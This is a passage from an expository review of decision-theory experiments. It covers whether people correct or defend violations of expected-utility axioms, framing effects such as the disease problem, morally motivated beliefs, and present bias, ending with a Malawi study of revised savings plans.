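People who accept an absurd rule may differ from everyone else, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also looked at those who had accepted both an axiom and its control. These people changed their lotteries in 40 per cent of their conflicts with the axiom and 19 per cent of their conflicts with the control. They also saw the two rules side by side, without any lotteries, and could drop either. Of those who dropped exactly one, 89 per cent dropped the control. Even so, the 19 per cent shows that some people will change a choice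 to fit whatever rule is on the screen, and they must account for part of the headline figure of 47 per cent.

The conflicts that people left unresolved fit neither of the definitions used so far. These people still want the rule, so they have not rejected it, but they kept the choice that breaks it, so they have not corrected a mistake. Tiredness may explain part of this. People left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved the first time an axiom came up and 40 per cent the last time, a gap that could be chance. In a second version of the experiment, subjects had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of using a rule. They accepted more rules, faced more conflicts and left 33 per cent unresolved the first time and 65 per cent the last time, a gap too large to be chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck also cite a view from Gilboa and colleagues that a person can hold a rule in general and make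 an exception in a particular case without having to give up either.

Independence is the rule that matters most for the dispute between Allais and Savage, and people changed their lottery choices to fit it in only about a third of their conflicts. One of the three problems that tested independence was a small-stakes version of the common ratio problem. People chose between $10 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $13.50, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $13.50. Thirty-seven people who had endorsed independence broke it in this problem. Eleven changed their choices to fit the rule, four dropped the rule and 21 left the conflict unresolved.

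Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter experiment on independence alone with 500 people online. Three-quarters endorsed independence and a quarter endorsed its opposite. When people's choices broke the rule they had endorsed, they changed their lottery choices to fit it 31 per cent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Online subjects pay less attention, which makes any difference harder to detect, but on these figures the revisions towards independence could all have come from people who would have followed any rule they had accepted.

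Subjects in the online experiment also took the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored below average changed their lottery choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36 against 17 per cent). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27 against 30 per cent). A defender of independence would have hoped to see the more reflective people favour the rule. People who changed their choices also responded faster than those who dropped the rule, first clicking after 28 seconds rather than 41.

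Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that such correlations have several explanations. The fast revisers may have felt strongly about the rule, or they may have used it to settle choices they had found hard. One participant wrote that the conflicting lotteries "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed all of those choices to follow the rule. In such a case, the person had no firm preference to correct and used the rule to form one.

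### A reanalysis, rule by rule

Other researchers soon began to cite the 47 per cent figure. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined 86 works that cite the experiment and found that 55 used it to motivate or support the idea that people who break axioms are making mistakes they would correct. Few asked whether this held for each axiom. Bayle and colleagues therefore reanalysed the original data, reproducing every main result, and changed the counting method.

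The original test compared 277 resolved conflicts over axioms with 69 over control rules as if each came from a different person. In fact some people supplied many of them, and the axioms with the most problems carried the most weight. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated one figure for each person and each rule she had both accepted and broken:

reconciliation rate = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

v₁ is the share of the relevant problems in which she broke the rule at first, and v₂ is the share in which she still broke it after revising her lotteries. A person who broke a rule in two of four problems and then corrected one of the two has a rate of (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.50, or one half. If people regard their violations of an axiom as mistakes, the rate should be higher for the axiom than for its control.

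The difference was reliable across all six pairs taken together. When Bayle and colleagues tested each pair separately, they found a reliable difference only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and not for dominance, independence, branch independence or consistency. Under the original method of testing, the difference for branch independence would also be reliable.

Of the four negative results, the one for independence has by far the strongest evidence, because the large online experiment produced the same result as the laboratory experiment. People who broke consistency changed their lotteries 79 per cent of the time, as often as for any axiom. The comparison with the control fails because only 5 per cent of subjects accepted control-consistency, which left just seven control violations. Bayle and colleagues say that testing this axiom needs a larger sample. Branch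 independence also had too few control violations, with eight, and only one choice problem tested it. The result for dominance rests on 16 control violations, but its correction rate was also low in itself.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment in March 2025 with 451 people in the United States. It covered only the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because enough people had accepted and broken both that axiom and its control for a fair comparison. They also changed some of the lotteries so that no choice was part of more than one conflict. In the original experiment, a single choice between two lotteries could conflict with several choices among three, so it was unclear which answer a person ought to revise.

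The main findings held up, but the effects were much smaller. Seventy-eight per cent of the new subjects accepted the axiom, and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, which 12 per cent had accepted in the original laboratory study. People who had accepted the axiom broke it 18 per cent of the time and those who had refused it 19 per cent, so accepting it again made no difference to behaviour. The average reconciliation rate was 21 per cent for the axiom and 7 per cent for the control, compared with 71 and 17 per cent in the laboratory. So people correct violations of this axiom more readily than violations of its opposite, but they left most of the online violations uncorrected even though they had said they wanted to follow the rule.

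Bayle and colleagues use complexity to explain why some axioms do better than others. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives compare whole lotteries, and a person can easily see that she took A in one case and B in another. Dominance, independence and branch independence require her to see lotteries as mixtures, or to add up probabilities across several prizes. She may like such a rule when she sees it as a diagram but still not understand why her own choice breaks it, even with an explanation on the screen. If complexity is the reason, confronting people with their inconsistencies will help only with rules that are easy to apply.

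Consistency doesn't fit this account well. It is the simplest of the six axioms, but it produced no reliable difference from its control, and people broke it more often than they broke branch independence. Bayle and colleagues also note that some problems were easier than others for reasons unrelated to the axiom. When one lottery is clearly the best, a person who chooses another probably wasn't paying attention and will recognize the mistake. When the lotteries are close in value but differ in risk, her choice may reflect a preference.

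Bayle and colleagues take the low correction rate for independence as a sign that people reject the axiom, in agreement with Humphrey and Kruse, and also as a sign that people cannot see the violation. These explanations are in tension, because only someone who understands the conflict can make an informed choice to break the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's data only partly separate the two. People dropped the rule in 16 per cent of conflicts over independence, which looks like rejection, but the 47 per cent they left unresolved could be either. Eli's subjects, who passed a test on the axiom and still made Allais's choices more often than any others, are better evidence that some people understand independence and do not want to follow it.

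### Regret as a reason to break a rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original experiment had made the axioms look more attractive than they are, partly because nothing in it reminded people why they might want to break one. One such reason is regret. A person may care about the prize she would have won had she chosen differently, as well as the prize she gets. A list of prizes and probabilities hides this, because it does not show which prizes come up together. Herweg and colleagues displayed their lotteries in a form that does. In the following problem, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and prizes are in euros:

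| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying 30 euros. Lottery 1 also has a 42 per cent chance of paying 9 euros, while Lottery 2 has a 38 per cent chance of paying that amount. Otherwise they pay nothing. Lottery 1 is therefore better by the dominance rule and worth 36 cents more on average. But a person who chooses Lottery 1 and sees a number above 80 gets nothing and knows that she could have had 30 euros from Lottery 2.

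Suppose her regret grows with the square of the sum she missed, so that missing 30 euros is much more than three times as bad as missing 9. Her expected regret from each lottery is then:

Lottery 1: 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² = 194.6

Lottery 2: 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122.2

If she cares enough about regret to give up 36 cents on average, she will take Lottery 2. In an earlier experiment, where the prizes were a third as large and in pounds, 42 per cent of 90 people chose Lottery 2. Decision theorists disagree about whether this choice is rational, but she has a reason for it that she could explain. The people who took the worse lottery in Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance problem probably had no such reason.

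Herweg and colleagues also left out the control rules, because a sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one, and they called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck had told subjects that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues only reminded theirs what they had chosen and what the assistant would have picked.

They also let everyone revise. In the original experiment, people saw a conflict only if they had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, and each conflict had its own screen. In the new one, each person reviewed all her choices relating to an axiom together, whether or not she had endorsed or broken it. If she had broken an axiom repeatedly, she could see this and take it as a reason to give up the axiom.

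The experiment tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a different version of consistency. None of these four axioms required subjects to think about mixtures of lotteries. Under this version of consistency, two lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities should be interchangeable, even if the prizes fall on different numbers. A person who cares about regret may well disagree, because moving a prize to other numbers changes what she could have won instead.

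The main results come from 237 people at the University of Bonn. They endorsed the axioms much less often than the Ohio students had: 83 per cent endorsed dominance, 68 per cent transitivity, 54 per cent consistency and 40 per cent branch independence. They broke an axiom in 41 per cent of cases when they had endorsed it and in 39 per cent when they had refused it.

Each of the 237 people had one pattern of behaviour for each of four axioms, which made 948 patterns to classify. A pattern counted as a mistake if the person broke the axiom at first, then changed her lotteries to comply and ended up endorsing it. It counted as an intentional violation if she broke the axiom at first, still broke it after the revision stage and ended up refusing it. In 59 per cent of the patterns, the person never broke the axiom. Another 16 per cent were hard to interpret, for example because the person ended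 up endorsing an axiom she still broke. Of the remaining quarter, about 240 patterns, about 70 per cent were intentional violations and 30 per cent were mistakes.

The share of clear-cut violations that were intentional was 91 per cent for branch independence, 75 per cent for consistency, 73 per cent for transitivity and 45 per cent for dominance.

More than half of the people fit no single category, because they treated different axioms differently or behaved ambiguously on at least one. Among the rest, about a quarter never broke an axiom, about a quarter corrected every violation, and about half stood by every violation.

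### Why the experiments disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck found that most resolved conflicts were mistakes, while Herweg and colleagues found that most clear-cut violations were intentional. Part of this apparent disagreement comes from which participants were included. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had refused an axiom at the start, as the original design did, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. It dropped to 13 per cent for dominance, a little under half for transitivity and consistency, and 63 per cent for branch independence.

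Both ways of counting can skew the result. Leaving out people who refuse a rule removes its clearest opponents, such as Allais. But including them may count people as opponents who have nothing against the rule. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway loses almost nothing by choosing for herself, and some people like to make their own choices.

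The two experiments also treat inaction differently. The original recorded people who changed nothing at the revision stage as leaving a conflict unresolved. The new one recorded people who had refused an axiom, broken it and then changed nothing as violating it intentionally, and it counted a violation as a mistake only if the person revised her lotteries. Tired or indifferent people would therefore raise the intentional share. Herweg and colleagues considered this and answered that people had changed their minds about the axiom in 29 per cent of the intentional violations, against 3 per cent of the mistakes. But in the other 71 per cent of intentional violations, the person had refused the axiom from the start and kept her earlier answers. Many of these people may have meant it, since they had all seen which option the assistant would have picked, but the intentional share of 70 per cent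 is probably too high as an estimate of considered rejection.

Demand effects are harder to measure. Herweg and colleagues think the original design pushed people towards the axioms. They cite Benjamin and colleagues, who had worried that it encouraged people to endorse the axioms, with no matching pressure to reject them. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that any pressure to accept rules should have worked for the control rules too, and only a tenth of their subjects accepted those. This rules out pressure to accept whatever is on the screen, but subjects may still have been able to tell which rules an economist would approve of, or the axioms may have looked better next to the control rules. The lower endorsement rates in Bonn are consistent with that suspicion but do not prove it, because Herweg and colleagues also changed the wording, the diagrams and one of the axioms, and added examples about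 ice cream.

How the lotteries were displayed affected revisions less than Herweg and colleagues had expected. They showed another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, as plain lists of prizes and probabilities. These lists do not show which prizes come up together, so people cannot see what they might regret. The intentional share of clear-cut violations stayed high, at 83 per cent for transitivity, 71 per cent for consistency and 87 per cent for branch independence. The desire to avoid regret may therefore explain fewer of these violations than the researchers had assumed, since people stood by them without that information.

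However, the display had a large effect on how often people broke one axiom, dominance. With plain lists, nobody broke it, because the better lottery was easy to spot. Nielsen and Rehbeck also used plain lists, but found that 85 per cent of people who endorsed dominance broke it, because the lotteries in that study were of a kind in which a line-by-line comparison favours the worse one.

The choice of lotteries also affects which violations people will correct, and this may explain more of the disagreement than any difference between the two groups of subjects. Herweg and colleagues did not test independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the two axioms for which the evidence of correction is strongest. Both teams tested the other, transitivity, but with very different problems. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 32 of the 41 violations came from a list of six choices between one risky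 lottery and a sure sum that rose from $14 to $16.50 in steps of 50 cents. People broke transitivity if they switched back and forth along the list, for example by taking $15 over the lottery and then the lottery over $15.50. It is hard to think of a reason for doing that. People corrected their choices in 22 of the 32 cases, and nobody gave up transitivity to keep their original choices. Herweg and colleagues instead used sets of three lotteries that regret theorists had designed to make people choose in a circle. In an earlier experiment with one of those sets, 21 of 100 people did this, preferring the first lottery to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

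## Which biases do people defend once they are told about them?

Someone who chooses in a circle to avoid regret cares about something that could happen to her. It is harder to see why the wording of a choice should matter when the facts are the same. A change in choice that comes only from wording is a framing effect, and the best-known example is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Experts expect a disease to kill 600 people, and the government can adopt one of two programmes. Some subjects read about lives saved:

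- Programme A will save 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Others read about deaths:

- Under Programme A, 400 people will die.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 234 Princeton students one of two versions of the same problem, which described the outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Of the students who read about lives saved, 28 per cent chose the risky programme, compared with 68 per cent of those who read about deaths. The gap was no smaller when students had to justify their choice, or among students who said they enjoy hard thinking.

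These answers break description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choices and judgements. People can follow this rule whatever their attitude to risk, so Allais's reasons for wanting security do not count against it. Tversky and his co-authors once called the rule "normatively unassailable".

### What people say when they see both versions

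Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that their subjects were puzzled by their own conflicting answers. Even after rereading the problem, they still wanted the safe programme in one version and the gamble in the other, yet they also "wish to obey invariance and give consistent answers". Kahneman later wrote that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them". This claim mattered because other researchers disputed whether the two versions were really equivalent, and Kahneman and Tversky had decided to leave that question to the person choosing, once she had considered both. But as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, Kahneman and Tversky supported the claim with anecdotes and no counts.

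Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, did count. She gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems, with the two halves of each pair separated by other questions. Then she showed them both halves together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way or differently. Five of the pairs show the range of answers:

| Pair of problems | Answered the two differently | Said they should be treated differently |
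|---|---|---|
| Disease problem: lives saved, or deaths | 65% | 10% |
| Petrol: a discount for cash, or a surcharge for credit | 23% | 0% |
| Price you would pay for a beer: from a fancy hotel, or from a run-down grocery | 55% | 60% |
| Playing tennis with a painful elbow: after paying $300 to join a club, or without paying | 77% | 73% |
| A bottle of old wine: your price to sell it, or to buy it | 77% | 80% |

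Frisch's text gives higher figures in places for the beer and tennis problems. On average, the students expected to play tennis 10.2 times in six months if they had paid the club $300 and 5.8 times if they had not. Economists would say that the $300 is gone whether or not they play and should not affect the decision, but most of the students thought it should.

Only the disease and petrol problems describe the same facts in different words. The students defended the biases in the other three, which change a fact that standard economic theory treats as irrelevant. At least 55 per cent of the students must have answered the disease problem inconsistently without thinking that its versions deserved different answers, which supports Kahneman and Tversky. But the students answered on a ten-point scale, so a shift of one point counted as a different answer. On the petrol problem, 23 per cent gave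 different answers to the different versions, although the average answers did not reliably differ.

Frisch's later experiments were less favourable to Kahneman and Tversky. McKenzie and colleagues report that in 1993 she looked only at people who had shown the framing effect on the disease problem. In one experiment 69 per cent of them said the two versions should be treated alike, and in another only 47 per cent did. The other 31 and 53 per cent did not see their inconsistent answers as an error.

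### Does the argument for invariance change their minds?

McKenzie and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people defend a framing effect only because nobody has explained the rule to them. Their paper is still in preparation, and the published summary gives percentages and averages but no sample sizes.

In the first experiment, a patient is considering a new treatment. Her doctor can tell her either that it cures 80 per cent of patients or that 20 per cent remain sick. A pie chart showed participants that both statements describe the same result. Participants then read an argument that the patient should ignore the wording, an argument that she should take it into account, both, or neither. Just over half thought it was in her best interest to let the wording influence her, and the arguments made no significant difference.

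The second experiment used a scenario, given in full in Liu's *Are Framing Effects Reasonable?*, in which a friend who knows a lot about food says that some ground beef is "85% lean" or, in the other version, "15% fat". Participants read both versions and rated how lean the beef was compared with other beef on the market. Forty-five per cent gave two different ratings. When participants saw the versions side by side and learned that only the wording differed, 15 per cent of all participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two agree. So at most a third of those who had given different ratings corrected themselves.

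Participants also rated how reasonable it was to give different answers, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 6.4 among people who had given different ratings and 3.3 among those who had given the same rating. Everyone then read an argument for each side, after which the first group's average rose slightly to 6.6 and the second group's rose to 4.4. Only 2 per cent changed their ratings of the beef. Explaining the rule against giving different answers had made it slightly less popular, although different wording of the two arguments might have changed that.

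The third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem. Seventy-one per cent of participants chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved, compared with 55 per cent when they read about deaths. About 20 per cent switched from safe to risky, so about 4 per cent must have switched the other way, presumably at random. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who showed the framing effect rated giving different answers to the two versions as fairly reasonable (1.3), and the others were neutral (0.1). Arguments for and against invariance barely changed either rating. This analysis includes only the 53 per cent of participants who showed that they understood the arguments by correctly answering a question about them, so it may not represent people in general.

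### When wording carries information

The argument for being influenced by the doctor or the friend rests on how people talk. "85% lean" and "15% fat" are logically equivalent, but speakers do not choose between such phrases at random. In an experiment published in 2006, Sher and McKenzie gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one. They asked participants to pour water from one into the other and then place "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. Participants used the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. To them, "half-empty" also indicated that the cup had once been full.

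A doctor's wording can work in the same way. Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the usual one. Doctors quote the cure rate for 80 per cent of the better treatments and 40 per cent of the worse ones, and otherwise quote the failure rate. A patient who knows these habits but not the usual results can work out the chance that her treatment is one of the better ones:

Doctor quotes the cure rate: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67 per cent

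Doctor quotes the failure rate: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25 per cent

If she ignored the wording, she would be throwing away evidence.

Leong and colleagues tested in 2017 whether people use such evidence. People valued a basketball player more when they read that he had "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he had "missed 60% of shots". A second group guessed how often a typical player scores, and those who read "made" tended to guess lower. The researchers then gave each guess to someone in a third group, who read both that the player had made 40% and that he had missed 60%. The guesses alone produced a similar difference in how this group valued him.

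In another experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball were much less affected by the wording, presumably because they already knew how a typical player performs. But they were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of a medical problem, so their resistance came from knowing the missing fact. This is strong evidence that other people had been using the wording to fill a gap in their knowledge.

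This defence has limits. Experimenters usually pick the wording at random, so it carries no information in the laboratory, although participants may reasonably assume that it does. The beef experiment also suited the defence unusually well, because participants judged how the beef compared with other beef, which is what the friend's wording would suggest. The defence is harder to apply to the disease problem, which describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. The wording would have to imply that one programme is better than the other, and McKenzie and colleagues know of no research showing that it does.

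Other researchers argue that the two versions of the disease problem do not state the same facts. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make Programme A better in the first version. In a 1995 study by Kühberger, the framing effect disappeared when the text said that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this reading explains framing effects in general, because they also occur with gambles for money, where people seem unlikely to read a sure gain as a minimum.

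### When there is no single right answer

For the disease problem, McKenzie and colleagues rely on incomplete preferences. Expected utility theory includes an axiom called completeness, which requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. If a person finds two options exactly equal, the smallest improvement to either one would make them prefer it, but a person with incomplete preferences may still have no preference after such an improvement.

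Suppose a woman gives flats points for quiet and for light. She is sure only that a point of quiet is worth between two and three points of light. Call that weight w. One flat scores 5 for quiet and 5 for light, and another scores 4 and 7.5. The difference in value between them is:

(5w + 5) − (4w + 7.5) = w − 2.5

The difference is negative if w is 2 and positive if w is 3, so her values don't determine which flat is better. That would still be true if the second flat scored slightly higher for light, at 7.6, because the difference would be w − 2.6. But if it scored only 6 for light, the difference would be w − 1, which is positive for every weight she accepts, so choosing the second flat would be a mistake.

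In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie distinguish this kind of imprecision from a conflict between values. A 2025 article they co-authored illustrates such a conflict with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. In the disease problem, a person may want both to guarantee that some people survive and to give everyone a chance. If she has no principle for choosing between these aims, wording that draws attention to one of them may decide her choice. She can then choose differently in the two versions without either choice being worse by her own values.

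In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cared only about that average would be indifferent between them. She could choose either programme in either version, even if her preferences were complete.

Incomplete preferences might also help to explain why people defend some of the other biases in Frisch's experiment. *Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) argues that such preferences can account for people's reluctance to part with what they own and their attention to money already spent. Suppose a man prefers a good bottle of wine to a slightly worse one, but cannot rank either against a concert ticket. He could swap the good bottle for the ticket and then the ticket for the worse bottle, ending up worse off even though neither swap went against his preferences. A habit of keeping what he has would protect him from this.

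Wording might sway people who have a clear preference as well as people whose preferences are incomplete, and their choices would look the same. A framing effect therefore does not show that someone's preferences are incomplete. To tell which case applies, a researcher would need to know something about the person's values from another source.

Choices that are harmless individually can also do harm in combination, as Kahneman and Tversky showed in 1984. Suppose a person prefers a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. She also prefers a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give her a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options she rejected would have given her a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Incomplete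 preferences cannot justify choosing the worse combination, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that it is an error, but they doubt that such cases are common outside the laboratory.

### Where description invariance still applies

Neither defence works when the wording gives a person no relevant information and her values already settle the matter. The philosopher Sarah Fisher gives an example in *Description invariance* (2023). A customer tries on several dresses, and a shop assistant asks her to rate the fit of the last one, calling it either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". The customer did not know the brand, but she has just worn the dress, so she learns nothing more about the fit from the name. If she would rate the fit higher on hearing the name, Fisher concludes, she is being a snob. She is not torn between two aims either, because the assistant asked only about the fit.

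Fisher contrasts her with a history student who admires Cicero's speeches and thinks less of Tully's, not knowing that Cicero and Tully are the same man. He has made no error of reasoning, because he believes they were different people who gave different speeches. Under Fisher's version of the rule, a person may judge the same thing differently under two descriptions only if she thinks the descriptions might refer to different things, and if that difference would justify different judgements.

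Fisher is less confident about asking people to compare both versions afterwards, which is how Kahneman and Tversky wanted to settle whether a framing effect was an error. Seeing the versions together might change how a person understands them. Someone might read "made 40% of his shots" as "at least 40%" when it stands alone, but as "exactly 40%" beside "missed 60%". Their two original answers would then have been reasonable, even if they now think the answers conflict. Fisher presents this as a possibility that still needs evidence.

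### Beliefs that people bend for moral reasons

People also defend biases in their factual beliefs. Psychologists had long assumed that people see themselves as objective and would correct a bias if they noticed it. But Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people sometimes notice a bias in their own beliefs and accept it for moral reasons. They call a belief biased if it depends partly on the good or bad effects of holding it, apart from whether it is true.

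They began by surveying two groups of 122 and 225 Americans about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". Participants said how far their evidence supported each claim, whether they believed it, and whether believing it would have moral value, such as making them a better friend or more useful to society. They believed 90 per cent of the claims that they thought their evidence favoured and 17 per cent of the rest. Among the fifth of claims with the greatest moral value, however, they believed 43 per cent of those that their evidence did not favour. Some of those claims were ones for which they thought the evidence was evenly balanced, so these beliefs did not always go against the evidence. Participants generally felt justified, with an average rating of 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

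Next, Cusimano and Lombrozo looked for moral bias as it happened. They used two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston in the 1990s, which had very similar methods. One found that white customers left larger tips than customers from ethnic minorities, and the other found no difference. Each of the 1,070 participants read about the methods and aims of one study, and some also read its results. Participants who learned that the first study had found a racial difference rated its quality lower than those who had not seen the result (3.49 against 3.84 out of 7). Participants rated the second study about the same whether or not they had seen its result.

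Participants then rated how much their evaluation had been influenced by their view of whether it is disrespectful to judge people's tipping by race. Those who had read about the racial difference reported more influence than those who had read only about that study's methods and aims (4.24 against 3.59 out of 7). Across all groups, 74 per cent said this view had influenced them the right amount.

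In another experiment with 700 people, 70 per cent accepted the finding of no racial difference, but only 53 per cent accepted the finding of a racial difference. Their earlier guesses had leaned slightly towards a difference, so prior beliefs do not explain the gap. Those who did not accept the racial difference rated their own moral bias about as high as other people's, although people usually see more bias in others than in themselves. Sixty per cent of all participants said moral bias had affected them as much as it should.

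In the last experiment, 800 people read about a Dutch study of adolescents with gender dysphoria who took drugs to delay puberty. Some read that the adolescents' psychological functioning had improved after two years, and others read that their gender dysphoria had not. Beforehand, participants had said how much they worried about wrongly concluding that such treatment helps and about wrongly concluding that it doesn't. Those who worried more about the first error were less likely to accept the improvement and more likely to accept the lack of change, even after allowing for what they had expected. Participants tended to say that the worry that matched their verdict had influenced it. For each worry, more than three-quarters said they had given it the right weight.

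Cusimano and Lombrozo found the same bias, and the same awareness of it, when they looked only at people who answered "the right amount". This check matters because people could choose that answer simply because it is the middle of the scale, or because they were hardly influenced at all. A wish to look good does not seem to explain the results of the first tipping experiment, since scores on a scale that measures it were almost unrelated to people's judgements. The participants approved of a bias they had noticed, but nobody gave them an argument against letting moral concerns affect factual beliefs, so the experiments do not show whether they would still approve after hearing one.

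Some of what they approved of may be sensible caution. People who withheld judgement counted as not accepting a finding, and it can be reasonable to want more evidence for a claim that would do harm if it were false. In an earlier review, *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo explain that many scholars think values can legitimately affect how much evidence scientists demand before distributing a vaccine, but should not affect whether they believe it is safe.

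The review also describes a case that caution cannot explain, in which a newlywed has evidence that his chance of divorce is 70 per cent. Participants thought he was more justified in believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70 per cent. They also agreed more strongly that he had enough evidence for his belief when he believed the chance was zero, although most had said that his evidence pointed to divorce.

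### Three reasons for defending a bias

If a person defends a bias because she has a real reason for it, the bias should fade when the reason no longer applies, as it did for people who already knew how a typical basketball player performs. Her agreement that the bias is reasonable is weaker evidence that she has such a reason, because people can agree with an argument that had nothing to do with their choice.

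Someone who defends a biased choice may also have misunderstood something. A patient might take "20 per cent remain sick" as a warning from her doctor when the clinic uses the same phrase for every treatment. Her reasoning is sound but she has a fact wrong, and she should change her answer once she learns of the clinic's policy. Other people misunderstand the argument itself. In the disease experiment, 47 per cent of participants failed the question that checked this, so their views would be weak evidence of whether people reject invariance.

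Or she may want to justify what she has already done. In both the beef and the disease experiments, people who had shown the framing effect thought it more reasonable than people who had not. Self-justification would produce this pattern, but so would some people having a good reason and acting on it. The doctor experiment helps to separate these explanations, because participants were judging an imaginary patient and had no answer of their own to justify. Just over half still thought the wording should influence her, so self-justification can't be the only reason people defend framing effects. It may still explain the result in the disease experiment, where participants had already made their own choices when they judged whether different answers were reasonable.

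## Which biases persist in people who call them errors?

Some people say that a choice is wrong and then make it again, whereas people who correct or defend a bias end up acting on what they believe. For example, a man plans on Sunday to go to the gym on Monday, prefers to stay on his sofa when Monday comes, and promises himself he will go on Tuesday. Economists often explain such behaviour by present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now, which makes them abandon earlier plans.

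### How present bias overturns a plan

Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, set out the standard model. A person values a series of satisfactions u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, one for each period starting now, as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary patience and is usually close to 1. The factor β is a weight between 0 and 1 on everything that happens later than now, and most estimates of it are well below 1. It is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model.

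Suppose a woman has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, and can choose between 10 units of value today and 15 next week. Today she compares 10 with 0.6 × 15, which is 9, and takes the 10. If both dates were a month later, she would compare 0.6 × 10, which is 6, with 9, and choose to wait. But when the month is up, she will switch to the 10, although she has learned nothing new about either option. Ordinary impatience, with β equal to 1 and δ below 1, would not change her ranking, because each extra week of delay reduces the later option's value by the same fraction whether the wait begins now or in a month.

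The same calculation applies to the gym. Suppose exercise takes 10 units of effort from the man on the day and brings him 15 units of health later. Going today is worth −10 + (0.6 × 15), or −1, so he stays at home. Going tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (−10 + 15), or 3, so he plans to go then.

Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake. A person might also favour immediate rewards because she doubts that others will keep their promises to pay her later. She would then have no self-control problem, and would always prefer more options to fewer.

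### Paying to remove an option

How people respond to their present bias depends on whether they expect it. A naive person believes she will follow her present plans, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts her own β. Many people fall in between. Suppose the woman in the example knows that she is present-biased but thinks her β will be 0.8. She expects that when the day comes, she will compare 10 with 12 and wait. She therefore sees no need to take precautions, and then she takes the 10.

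A person who expects to give in to temptation can make a commitment that restricts her later choices, as a smoker does when she flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. Keeping an option open is normally harmless and may prove useful if circumstances change, so someone who sacrifices something to remove an option must expect it to harm her. That sacrifice is better evidence that she disowns her later choice than a remark that she ought to have more willpower, which requires no sacrifice.

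Demand for commitment is imperfect evidence that people regard their later choices as errors. Ericson and Laibson describe models in which resisting temptation is unpleasant, so a person would pay to have the cake taken away even if she was never going to eat it. She rejects the craving, but she makes no later choice that she could call an error. Few people buy commitments at all, and even in experiments most will pay very little for one. Naivety could explain some of this, since people who do not foresee a problem will not pay to prevent it. They may still come to regard their later choices as errors.

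### Farmers in Malawi revise their plans

An experiment that lets people revise a plan can detect present bias in naive people too. Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Revising Commitments*, ran one with 2,142 husbands and wives in tobacco-growing households in rural Malawi. Each person divided 20 beans, worth 2,000 kwacha in total or roughly a month's wages, between two payments 30 days apart. Beans put towards the later payment earned interest of between 10 and 100 per cent. In some decisions the payments were due in 1 and 31 days, and in others they were due in 61 and 91 days. The researchers chose the lean season before the harvest, when these families had almost no cash and could hardly borrow, so the date of a payment largely determined when a family could spend it.

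Shortly before day 61, the researchers paid 661 of these people a surprise visit. They laid out the beans as each person had first placed them and asked her to divide another 20 as she now wished. Sixty-five per cent changed their allocation. Among those who changed, 52 per cent moved money to the earlier date and 48 per cent to the later one. Present bias would push everyone towards the earlier date.

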